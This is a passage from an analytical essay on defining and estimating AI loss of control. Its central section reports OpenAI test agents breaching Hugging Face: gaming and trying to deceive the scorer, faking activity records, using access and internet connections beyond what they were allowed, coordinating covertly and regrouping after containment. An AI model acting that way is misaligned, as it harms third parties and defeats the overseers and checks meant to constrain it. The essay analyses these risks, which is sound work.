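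| Carlsmith, original figure | Existential catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking | By 2070 | None | About 5% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction from AI | Ten years | None | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None | None | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, as reported | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

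### Ratings of a single model

Developers also assess the risks of individual models in documents called system cards. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites two that Anthropic issued in April 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. A developer can express a risk in words without giving a percentage. For example, a hypothetical card might rate the risk of catastrophe from a model's misalignment as "very low".

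The event is a catastrophe to which this one model contributes. The period is however long the model stays in use, perhaps a year, and the conditions include the developer's monitoring and limits on access. The rating and the 10 percent median for all future AI could both be right. If "very low" means one in a thousand, and companies release 30 such models a year for ten years, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 26 percent, assuming the risks are independent and constant.

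A developer can base a rating in words on tests of an existing system, and the rating does not suggest more precision than the tests support. But one reader may take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another may take it to mean one in twenty. Some ratings are not probabilities, such as "weakly plausible", which Uuk and colleagues chose as a grade for evidence.

### One respondent with three answers

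Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher fills in a survey with only one box for "the risk of loss of control of AI by 2035". She puts the probability that at least one agent exceeds its limits at 100 percent, because agents have already done so. She gives a 20 percent chance to an extremely costly event that people eventually reverse, and a 3 percent chance to humanity permanently losing control over its future.

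Whatever number she writes, a report could accurately call it her estimate of "the risk of loss of control". She would seem to think disaster is certain if she wrote 100, and fairly relaxed if she wrote 3. The definitions policymakers already use give different answers too. Her answer is 100 under a broad reading of the single sentence in the EU's Code. It is between 20 and 23 under the 2026 wording of the *International AI Safety Report*, "extremely costly or impossible", depending on how much she thinks the two larger events overlap.

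Suppose that 100 researchers all hold exactly her beliefs. In the first year of the survey, 10 of them read the phrase as meaning any agent that exceeds its limits, 30 as the costly event and 60 as permanent loss. The mean estimate is 17.8 percent and the median is 3 percent. Over the next year, a widely publicized breach changes how some of them read the phrase, and the groups become 30, 30 and 40. Their beliefs about AI stay the same, but the mean rises to 37.2 percent and the median to 20 percent.

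Neither mean is an estimate for any single event, just like the average in the imagined survey of specialists earlier. Each median does correspond to a single event, but the event differs from year to year, so the apparent rise from 3 to 20 compares an estimate for permanent loss with one for a recoverable disaster. A larger sample would not help, because it would only measure the same mixture of events more precisely.

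Even careful forecasters have reported an estimate as though it measured something else. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would later say that AI progress most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of the rapid scenario, and the institute corrected the wording after a critic objected.

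### What a usable estimate must specify

An estimate of loss of control is usable only if a reader can tell, at a minimum:

- the event, including how severe it is, whether people can recover, and whether loss of control is the event itself or only its cause;
- whose control is at stake, and over what, whether one model or AI systems in general;
- the start and end of the period;
- the conditions, such as the pace of AI progress and whether governments act;
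- who answered, and whether the figure is one person's view, a mean or a median.

The hypothetical survey could have avoided most of these problems with three answer boxes and slightly longer wording. For one box, it could have asked for the probability that, before the end of 2035 and without new international limits on AI, AI systems enter a period of at least five years in which no government or company can stop them. Five years stands in for "permanently", which nobody can check, but it would wrongly include a loss of control that people reversed in the sixth year. Survey designers have to accept some error of this kind if they want a question that can be scored.

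A sceptic could argue that this care is wasted because nobody knows the true probability. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable, but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Carlsmith describes his own numbers as "subjective, unstable", and his result is sensitive to them. Lowering each of his six probabilities by ten percentage points reduces the result to 1.6 percent, while raising each by ten (and capping the last at 100) increases it to 12.7 percent.

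Survey answers also change with details that should not matter. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how they were asked. They add that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting in general.

Expert estimates also differ when the event is precisely defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel placed a quarter of the total probability of its smaller event by 2031, which implies roughly a 15 percent chance by then. The 272 experts gave each of 18 risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, mostly with a higher death threshold. Those figures are very hard to reconcile unless the 18 risks nearly always occur together, or the experts were adding up losses that the panel would not have treated as one event.

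The conflict between those two groups is visible only because both surveys state a threshold and a period. If both had used only the phrase "loss of control", the same gap might have come from the groups reading the phrase differently, and nobody could have told whether it did. The sceptic is still right that better wording cannot supply knowledge that nobody has, and a usable estimate should come with its spread and the reasons behind it.

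## The Hugging Face breach and the argument from incidents to catastrophe

The surveys came too early to show whether the incidents of 2026 should have changed anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The July breach of Hugging Face is the best test case because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have all published accounts of it.

### The breach

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can hack. Each agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI intended them to have no contact with the internet or with each other. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its products to measure the models' full hacking ability.

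According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Most of the agents that caused the breach ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. These agents rarely gave up, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed with each other were among the unsolved 198.

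Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave messages for each other on an internal service, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model that was also taking the test.

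Within hours, the agents had a general method for producing the correct flag. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they inferred that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool the scorer, including faking parts of their own activity records. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents obtained the flag, and the company writes that they did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

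Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running on its platform. OpenAI says the breach did not affect its own products or customer data.

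### Detection and containment

The agents had begun to behave this way two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the internal service asking other agents for a file it lacked. In late May, an internal team noticed the messaging and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

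By then agents had administrator control of the service, and on 4 July their traffic made it fail. The security team took it offline, revoked the access the agents had gained, and rebuilt the service. The leaders of the response did not realize the agents had been cooperating. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers, and an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network finally led to a full response. Early on 20 July, responders shut down six programs and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also found stolen Hugging Face credentials, some of which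 Hugging Face had already replaced, and concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

The attack on Hugging Face ended a week before OpenAI knew about it. It wound down on 12 and 13 July after many of the agents' runs stopped, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many stopped when they did.

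The investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the questions and dates they could examine and could redact anything not public. Because there were so many long transcripts, they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the research.

### Four descriptions of the breach

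Everyone who has described the breach agrees that no human directed the individual steps. They differ about what kind of event it was.

OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot", evidence of what highly capable agents can do "without proper safeguards". It names four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Its wording makes the danger depend on a lack of safeguards, which OpenAI says it is now fixing. OpenAI adds that the guardrails on its products would have identified the agents' conduct as unsafe. That is reassuring about the products, but it raises the question of why OpenAI tested its most persistent model without those guardrails.

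Wijk and colleagues call the breach a "misalignment incident", which emphasizes what the agents were trying to do. They conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The difference matters because an agent that steals answers is cheating, while one that studies the scorer in order to deceive it is attacking a form of oversight, even if the scorer is only a program. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so it offers little evidence about them.

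The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed, published a brief on the breach in September. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), uses "loss of control" for any case in which people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. This incident-scale definition is very close to the one in the EU's Code. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* presents it as a practical threshold rather than a science-fiction doomsday.

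By that definition, OpenAI had lost control by 8 July, since it was failing to constrain its agents. Yet in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page that introduces the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the breach as a warning of "one possible route to loss of human control over AI". "Loss of human control" must mean something larger here, because the breach already met the earlier definition. Elsewhere on the page, the panel calls the larger event "severe loss of control", which is clearer, and states that it does not estimate its probability or timing.

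Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, said in the press release that people could lose control of a system if its goal is misaligned, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. He said all three conditions "came together in a real system". Under the panel's definition, he was explaining how an incident came about. But Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 definition would exclude the breach because people regained control within days. A reader who knows him from that work could easily think he meant that the conditions for a catastrophe had been met.

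Stuart Russell moved between the two scales more openly. Hindustan Times reports that at its November summit he said "we are already seeing significant loss of control events", and gave the breach as his example. Those events are incidents, which can be listed and dated, but at the same summit he also asked a civilizational question: how people can "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves". His theory of fixed objectives gives him a reason to connect the two scales. In his account, OpenAI asked the agents to do well in an exam and they stole from another company to do so, which is the failure the theory predicts.

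His summary of the facts was somewhat loose. He said the agents came back from Hugging Face and took control of "a large part of OpenAI". The technical report describes administrator access to one research cluster. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different model and used material that earlier agents had left.

### The argument in five premises

Someone who wants to argue from the breach to a catastrophe needs at least these premises:

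1. AI agents have pursued goals that nobody assigned to them.
2. The safeguards meant to confine them failed.
3. Agents will become more capable.
4. Safeguards may not improve as quickly.
5. A later failure, involving more capable agents, could be one from which humanity never recovers.

The conclusion is that present incidents are evidence of a serious risk of civilizational-scale loss of control. The table shows how much the breach supports each premise and whose control the premise concerns.

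| Premise | Support from the breach | Whose control, and over what |
|---|---|---|
| Unassigned goals | Strong | OpenAI's, over its agents |
| Failed safeguards | Strong, for a deliberately reduced set | OpenAI's and Hugging Face's, over their computers |
| Growing capability | Almost none, since one event cannot show a trend | None in particular |
| Lagging safeguards | Some | AI companies', over future agents |
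| No recovery | None | Humanity's, over its future |

A critic could object to the claim about goals, because many of the agents seem to have used forbidden means to pursue the goal of passing the test, which OpenAI did assign them. But OpenAI also found agents that had stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and were gathering access and information for the "collective", which nobody had assigned them to do. One of them wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

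The claim that safeguards are lagging rests mostly on events in the two months before July. People at OpenAI saw several signs of the problem but did not connect them, and the repairs made in early July held for about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also raises the question of whether safeguards can keep up with models that are increasingly good at finding security flaws. However, a company that overlooked its own alerts can improve its safeguards a great deal simply by reading those alerts.

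In the last premise, the meaning of "control" shifts from companies controlling their agents to humanity controlling them. The breach is not an example of failure on that larger scale. Hugging Face could still replace its passwords, OpenAI could still switch off the model, and governments were never involved. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that agents able to escape their developer could also overcome everyone else who might stop them. Carlsmith gave 40 percent to a similar step in his calculation.

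The words "may" and "could" also make the argument easier to accept than it should be, because they weaken its conclusion to the claim that a catastrophe is possible. Few people deny that, and the dispute is about how probable a catastrophe is.

The case for catastrophe can be made without starting from incidents. Uuk and colleagues summarize a 2025 argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Its premises are that people can build systems capable of this; that they will, because competing developers cannot coordinate; that some of those systems will be misaligned, because alignment is extremely difficult; and that misaligned systems will try to disempower humanity, because doing so helps with almost any goal. The breach provides evidence for the premise about misalignment and a little for the last one, but people who accepted Dung's argument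 in June 2026 already had most of their reasons for doing so.

### Shared mechanisms

Defenders of the argument from incidents can say that the breach and the feared catastrophe would have the same causes, most clearly reward hacking. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the prototype and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour because it sometimes led to higher scores. If a developer trains a much more capable model in the same way, it should expect that model to develop the same habit and be better at it.

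Making a system more capable does not necessarily correct such a fault. In passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the UN panel distinguishes between a system that gives a wrong answer through ignorance and one whose actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's. The first makes fewer errors as it becomes more competent, but better planning can strengthen the unwanted behaviour of the second.

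The agents also identified roughly where the limits were. One reasoned that its attack on an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" but would serve the goal. Another paused because its instructions covered only the assigned target, and a fellow agent then wrote "GO" and gave it six minutes. Restoring the forgotten rules stopped the agents that Ying and colleagues tested, but it would probably have had less effect on the July agents because they had already noticed the problem.

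Much of what the agents acquired would have been useful for almost any goal. Passwords, administrator accounts and a private communication channel can help an agent cheat on a test, and would also help one trying to avoid replacement. This is what theorists mean by instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. Before 2026, the evidence for it came largely from mathematics and artificial experiments.

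All of this makes it more likely that later agents will misbehave in similar ways on a larger scale, but it is much weaker evidence that they would win a conflict with humans.

### Containment and its limits

Sceptics can point out that people ended the breach. Once OpenAI's responders understood what was happening, they removed the agents' accounts and programs within hours, without having to cut off a city's electricity or get the agents to cooperate. The breach did not test whether people could stop far more capable agents, or agents that had spread to computers all over the world, and it caused no irreversible harm on a civilizational scale.

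Some people who examined the breach were not very alarmed by the agents' motives. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and described it as mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously. Greenblatt, who is much more worried about AI in general, reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. A person who fears catastrophe can accept both observations, because the dangerous machine Russell describes also breaks things only because they are in the way.

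The breach also has a more ordinary explanation, which is poor security practices. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concentrates on gaps in monitoring and governance, as expected of a firm that advises security professionals. The UN panel also calls it the "default interpretation" that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, though it considers the agents' goals a graver concern. If better security practices would have prevented the breach, it is mainly evidence about those practices.

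Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had given a more general reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people would give an AI system power over important matters only after it had proved reliable in minor ones, so they would find out early if it pursued its goals recklessly. They also expect familiar methods, such as limiting each program's access to what it needs, to keep working. The breach partly supports their argument, since OpenAI discovered a reckless model before releasing it. But they assume that people grant AI systems their power, and in July the agents took administrator access that nobody had given them.

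"Containment succeeded" is also a generous summary. It describes OpenAI's work after 19 July fairly well, but containment had failed repeatedly since May, and the attack on another company ended before OpenAI noticed it. Eight days passed between the first intrusion at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to act. The agents did little lasting damage in that time because their goal was to pass a test. If their goal had been to establish themselves somewhere OpenAI could not reach, eight days might have been long enough to make recovery much harder, though nobody knows whether they were capable of doing so.

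The objection therefore weakens the inference to catastrophe but does not show that people could contain the next case. The UN panel also takes this position. It does not predict severe loss of control, but it declines to treat the lack of a prediction as evidence that agents will remain controllable.

### Laboratory evidence

Researchers can study the mechanisms without waiting for another breach. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that theorists consider necessary for a power-seeking system to escape control. One is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it later. Another is situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances.

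| Property | Verdict on the evidence |
|---|---|
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

The verdicts depend on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property in question, so that apparent deception is not just a model repeating a pattern from its training data. Content validity is whether the test covers every important part of the property. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. Three of the researchers separately scored each study on all three, and the majority decided. A single failing score made a study "speculative".

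None of the studies had high external validity. This was the most common weakness, and it largely explains why the overall verdict for loss of control is only "weakly plausible". The verdict is a grade for the evidence, so it does not mean that the probability is low. Uuk and colleagues also declined to combine the eight verdicts into one estimate, because nobody knows whether a system with all eight properties would escape control. Since they chose studies partly for their influence, the sample probably contains too many dramatic findings.

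The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it includes neither the prototype nor the breach. The July breach supplied some of the realism that the experiments lacked, since the agents attacked a real company's servers. Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, but OpenAI accidentally did so for some of them. The breach is strong evidence of reward hacking in a realistic setting. The evidence for situational awareness is mixed, because the agents reasoned at length about how OpenAI would score them but got it wrong. Their conduct mostly involved gaining access and fooling a scorer, so it provides less evidence about self-preservation or autonomous replication.

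The breach is also weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be. Agents running on different models shared one message board, so it is hard to tell from the record whether the prototype's persistence or the unsolvable tasks mattered more.

### How far one incident should move an estimate

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the world is either high-risk, meaning that developing more capable agents along current lines will lead to a civilizational-scale loss of control, or low-risk, meaning that it won't. Someone starts with a 5 percent probability that the world is high-risk, a figure chosen for illustration, and then learns of the breach.

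How far she should move depends on how likely such a breach was in each kind of world. Let $H$ stand for the high-risk world and $E$ for the breach. If she thinks that the breach had a 90 percent chance of happening in a high-risk world and a 60 percent chance in a low-risk one, then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.6} \approx 0.073$$

Her estimate goes up from 5 percent to about 7. If she thinks that the breach had only a 10 percent chance in a low-risk world, then

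$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

The same breach now raises her probability of catastrophe to about 32 percent. The only number that changed is the chance of the breach in a world where no catastrophe is coming, and most of the arguments above are about that number. If careless security and impossible tasks were enough to cause the breach, it could easily have happened in a low-risk world, and 60 percent is reasonable. But if only a deep flaw in how developers train agents would lead hundreds of them to cooperate in an attack they recognized as unauthorized, 10 percent is closer.

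Neither number is easy to defend precisely. A figure between them seems most reasonable, because ordinary mistakes explain how the agents got out much better than they explain what the agents did next.

The result also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who began at 0.1 percent and accepted the more alarming pair of likelihoods would reach only about 0.9 percent, even though he and the person at 32 percent would agree on how strong the evidence from the breach is.

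The successful shutdown is also evidence, but it is weak. Present agents are probably easy to stop in both high-risk and low-risk worlds, since the danger in a high-risk world comes from later agents. If OpenAI's chance of regaining control was 95 percent in a high-risk world and 99 percent in a low-risk one, learning that it succeeded lowers the estimated probability of a high-risk world from 7.3 percent to 7.0 percent.

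After the first few incidents at the same few companies, each further one should count for much less. The incidents have common causes, so even people in a low-risk world would by then expect more of them. Treating ten incidents as independent, each with the milder likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.6, would wrongly raise the estimate from 5 percent to 75 percent.

### A record without a catastrophe

Optimists can make a statistical argument of their own. None of the Loss of Control Observatory's 1,600 or more cases from 2026 led to a civilizational catastrophe. If each incident has the same unknown probability $p$ of ending in one, and the incidents are independent, the chance of 1,600 incidents without a catastrophe is $(1-p)^{1600}$. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

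$$(1-p)^{1600} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.0019$$

The record therefore rules out, at the usual standard of confidence, a risk above about 0.19 percent per incident, or one in 530.

Even a small risk per incident adds up when incidents are common. If the true risk were at that upper bound, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 1,600 incidents, which would take about eight months at the 2026 rate. Almost nobody believes the risk is that high, but the record alone cannot rule it out. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million harmless incidents.

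The bound looks tighter than it is because it assumes the cases are independent. Many cases involve the same models failing for the same reasons. If the 1,600 cases contain only as much information as 100 independent ones, the upper bound rises to about 3 percent per incident.

More seriously, the calculation is reassuring only if future systems resemble present ones. Most of the recorded agents could not have caused a catastrophe whatever they tried, so we can learn little from their record about agents that could. The count also leaves out any route to catastrophe that involves no incidents, such as a gradual loss of human influence.

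### Minor accidents and major ones

Safety specialists have argued about a similar inference for nearly a century. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. They concluded that small and large accidents have the same causes, so a factory that prevents the small ones will also prevent the large ones.

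Critics have shown why it would be unwise to use Heinrich's ratio to estimate the number of AI catastrophes from minor incidents such as deleted files. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check the original records, and that minor injuries in American workplaces had fallen much faster than serious ones. If both had the same causes, they should have fallen at about the same rate.

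The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people, is the standard example. The refinery's personal injury rate had been falling, and an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken this for a sign that its processes were safe. In *Failure to Learn* (2008), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins explains that personal safety and process safety involve different hazards. Gloves and handrails prevent cuts and falls, but they don't prevent a tower from being overfilled with fuel.

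This criticism applies to both sides of the AI debate. A rise in the number of chatbots that misreport their work does not show that a catastrophe is approaching, and a company that halves that number has not necessarily made a catastrophe less likely.

Heinrich's critics do not deny that a small event can predict a large one when both have the same mechanism. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time, so the core was undamaged. Eighteen months later, the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, at nearly full power, and part of the core melted. Someone who had studied Davis-Besse closely might have prevented the accident, but the connection would not have shown up in a count of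 every minor fault at American reactors.

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that treats such events as precursors. Its analysts take a real event, work out what else would have had to go wrong to damage the core, and estimate the probability of those further failures. This method suits the Hugging Face breach better than Heinrich's triangle does, because it uses the details of one serious case rather than the number of trivial ones.

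For the breach to have become a civilizational-scale loss of control, the agents would have needed at least a goal that outlasted the test, a way to keep running on computers outside OpenAI's control, the ability to stay hidden or survive discovery, and enough power to defeat governments trying to stop them. If each of those had a one in ten chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four was one in 10,000. If each had a one in three chance, it was about one in 80. The nuclear analysts have decades of data on how often valves and pumps fail, but nobody has comparable data for any of these four conditions, and the chances will change with each new model. Tests could narrow some of the estimates, particularly tests of whether a model can keep itself running on outside computers and how long a company takes to notice.

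## Gradual disempowerment as loss of control without an incident

The nuclear analysts' method requires a real event to start from. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over society a little at a time, might never produce such an event. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence this way without any AI system trying to seize power, and that humanity might never recover.

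### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that the economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want. People keep them that way partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work, spending and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and for over a century about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because her own work earns her the money to pay for it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move to other work. If AI does nearly every task better and more cheaply, wages shrink, so households spend less and firms have less reason to make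 what people want. Firms that insist on close human oversight also lose business to less strict competitors.

The state has needed people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that gets its revenue from AI with a rentier state, which gets most of its money from something like oil and so depends less on its citizens. Such a state can spend the money on keeping the elite and the army loyal. An automated army would remove a further check, because human soldiers sometimes refuse orders. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, draws the same comparison but claims that most citizens of rentier states, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. That is wrong about both countries. Many Saudis live comfortably but have very little say in how they are governed. This makes the comparison more useful, because it shows that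 people can be disempowered without being poor.

Ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, which has limited culture. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but one that AI systems write, spread and select could survive despite the damage it does to people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that problems can spread between the economy and the state as easily as one can correct the other. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on the state for their income, and it no longer needs their taxes. The companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to keep the arrangement in place.

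The mildest outcome in "Gradual Disempowerment" is relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain food, land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

### Active and passive loss of control

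The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls this kind of failure *passive* loss of control. People hand important decisions to systems whose reasoning is too opaque, complex or fast to check, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition can push a company or government to delegate more than it would like. In *active* loss of control, by contrast, AI systems work against human oversight, for instance by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown.

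Both active and passive loss of control can happen at incident scale. It is active when an AI agent in a warehouse ignores a stop command. It is passive when doctors at a clinic approve an AI system's scan readings without reviewing them, and the clinic can fix this by requiring them to review the readings again. Gradual disempowerment is mostly passive loss of control that has spread through a whole civilization and that nobody can undo.

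Researchers have concentrated on active loss of control. The 2025 edition says that passive scenarios have been studied particularly little, and both the 2026 edition's section on loss of control and the evidence review by Uuk and colleagues leave them out.

Some accounts of gradual loss of control include an event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes smaller AI harms that weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. An incident register would record the trigger, but too late to be of much use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control similarly, but adds that no single agent causes it through a single defining event.

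### A country that comes to rest on AI

The table below shows an invented country that starts with ordinary taxes and an ordinary civil service. The third column gives the share of government revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. By the end, nearly all the rest comes from AI companies.

| Year | What changes | Revenue from people | Entry in an incident register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI drafts tax assessments, and an official checks each one | 80% | None |
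| 2031 | Officials approve drafts in batches because they are nearly always right; the tax office stops hiring trainees | 70% | None |
| 2034 | An agent exceeds its payment limit and pays 4,000 pensions twice; the ministry stops it the same day and recovers the money | 58% | One control incident |
| 2038 | Parliament votes for a basic income, paid for by taxing AI companies | 42% | None |
| 2042 | AI drafts the national budget, and the committee that reviews the budget relies on AI as well | 25% | None |
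| 2046 | A party wins an election on a promise to return these decisions to people, then drops the plan | 12% | None |

No machine resists the new government in 2046. Ministers ask the finance ministry's system what would happen if they carried out their plan. It answers honestly and accurately that the AI companies would move abroad, the basic income would stop within months, and the civil service no longer has enough people who know how to run a tax office. The system would shut down if ministers ordered it to, but they decide not to give the order.

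An incident register would hold one entry in 18 years, for the overpaid pensions, which mattered least of the actions in the table. None of the actions meets California's injury condition, because nobody was hurt. The US agencies' definition covers only the pension error, because somebody had requested every other action. A search for deceptive AI would find nothing. The revenue share fell by less than four percentage points a year on average, so no single year stands out.

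Operators therefore did not lose control at incident scale, since each could still direct, correct and stop its own systems. But no government could deliver the goal that voters had chosen. Barrett and colleagues note, as a general point about engineered systems, that each AI may work exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard. Kulveit and colleagues say that society can likewise drift away from human interests while each system follows its local instructions.

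Loss of control is civilizational in scale only if what happened in this country happens nearly everywhere and lasts. Even then, if the influence that voters lost went to the owners of AI companies, most people have lost power but humanity has not, because some humans still hold it. Kulveit and colleagues expect owners and ministers to face pressure to delegate too, since those who insist on deciding for themselves would lose to rivals who let AI decide. Their conclusion that humanity would lose control depends on this claim, which needs more support than the claim that ordinary citizens would lose influence.

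### Votes and ownership

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, considers the worry that its proposed AI-run corporations would speed up disempowerment. It answers in part that the remedies are political, because people "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI".

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A government that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their service as soldiers would also lose less by ignoring them or taking away their rights.

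As long as the systems stay obedient, that reply is weaker than it looks. A parliament with an obedient civil service and police force may carry out voters' wishes more fully than any parliament can today, when officials can stall and companies can hide money. Norway gives some reason for hope, since it was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs people to staff its ministries, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing people altogether.

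Owning shares in AI companies is another defence, because shareholders would receive an income without working. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's objection that owning capital does not preserve power when an economy changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy was rich at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose households own half of a country's wealth, their holdings grow by 5 percent a year, and total wealth grows by 20 percent a year. After 20 years the households are more than two and a half times as rich, but they own only about 3.5 percent of the total. They could avoid this by holding shares in the fastest-growing companies and reinvesting what they earn. But most households start with few shares, so ownership protects most people only if somebody gives them a stake early.

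### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens it but none that slows it. He argues that people notice what is happening to them and organize, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and as screenwriters did when they went on strike to demand rules on the use of AI. He also doubts that AI will spread evenly, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, and argues that a loss of influence in one region need not become global.

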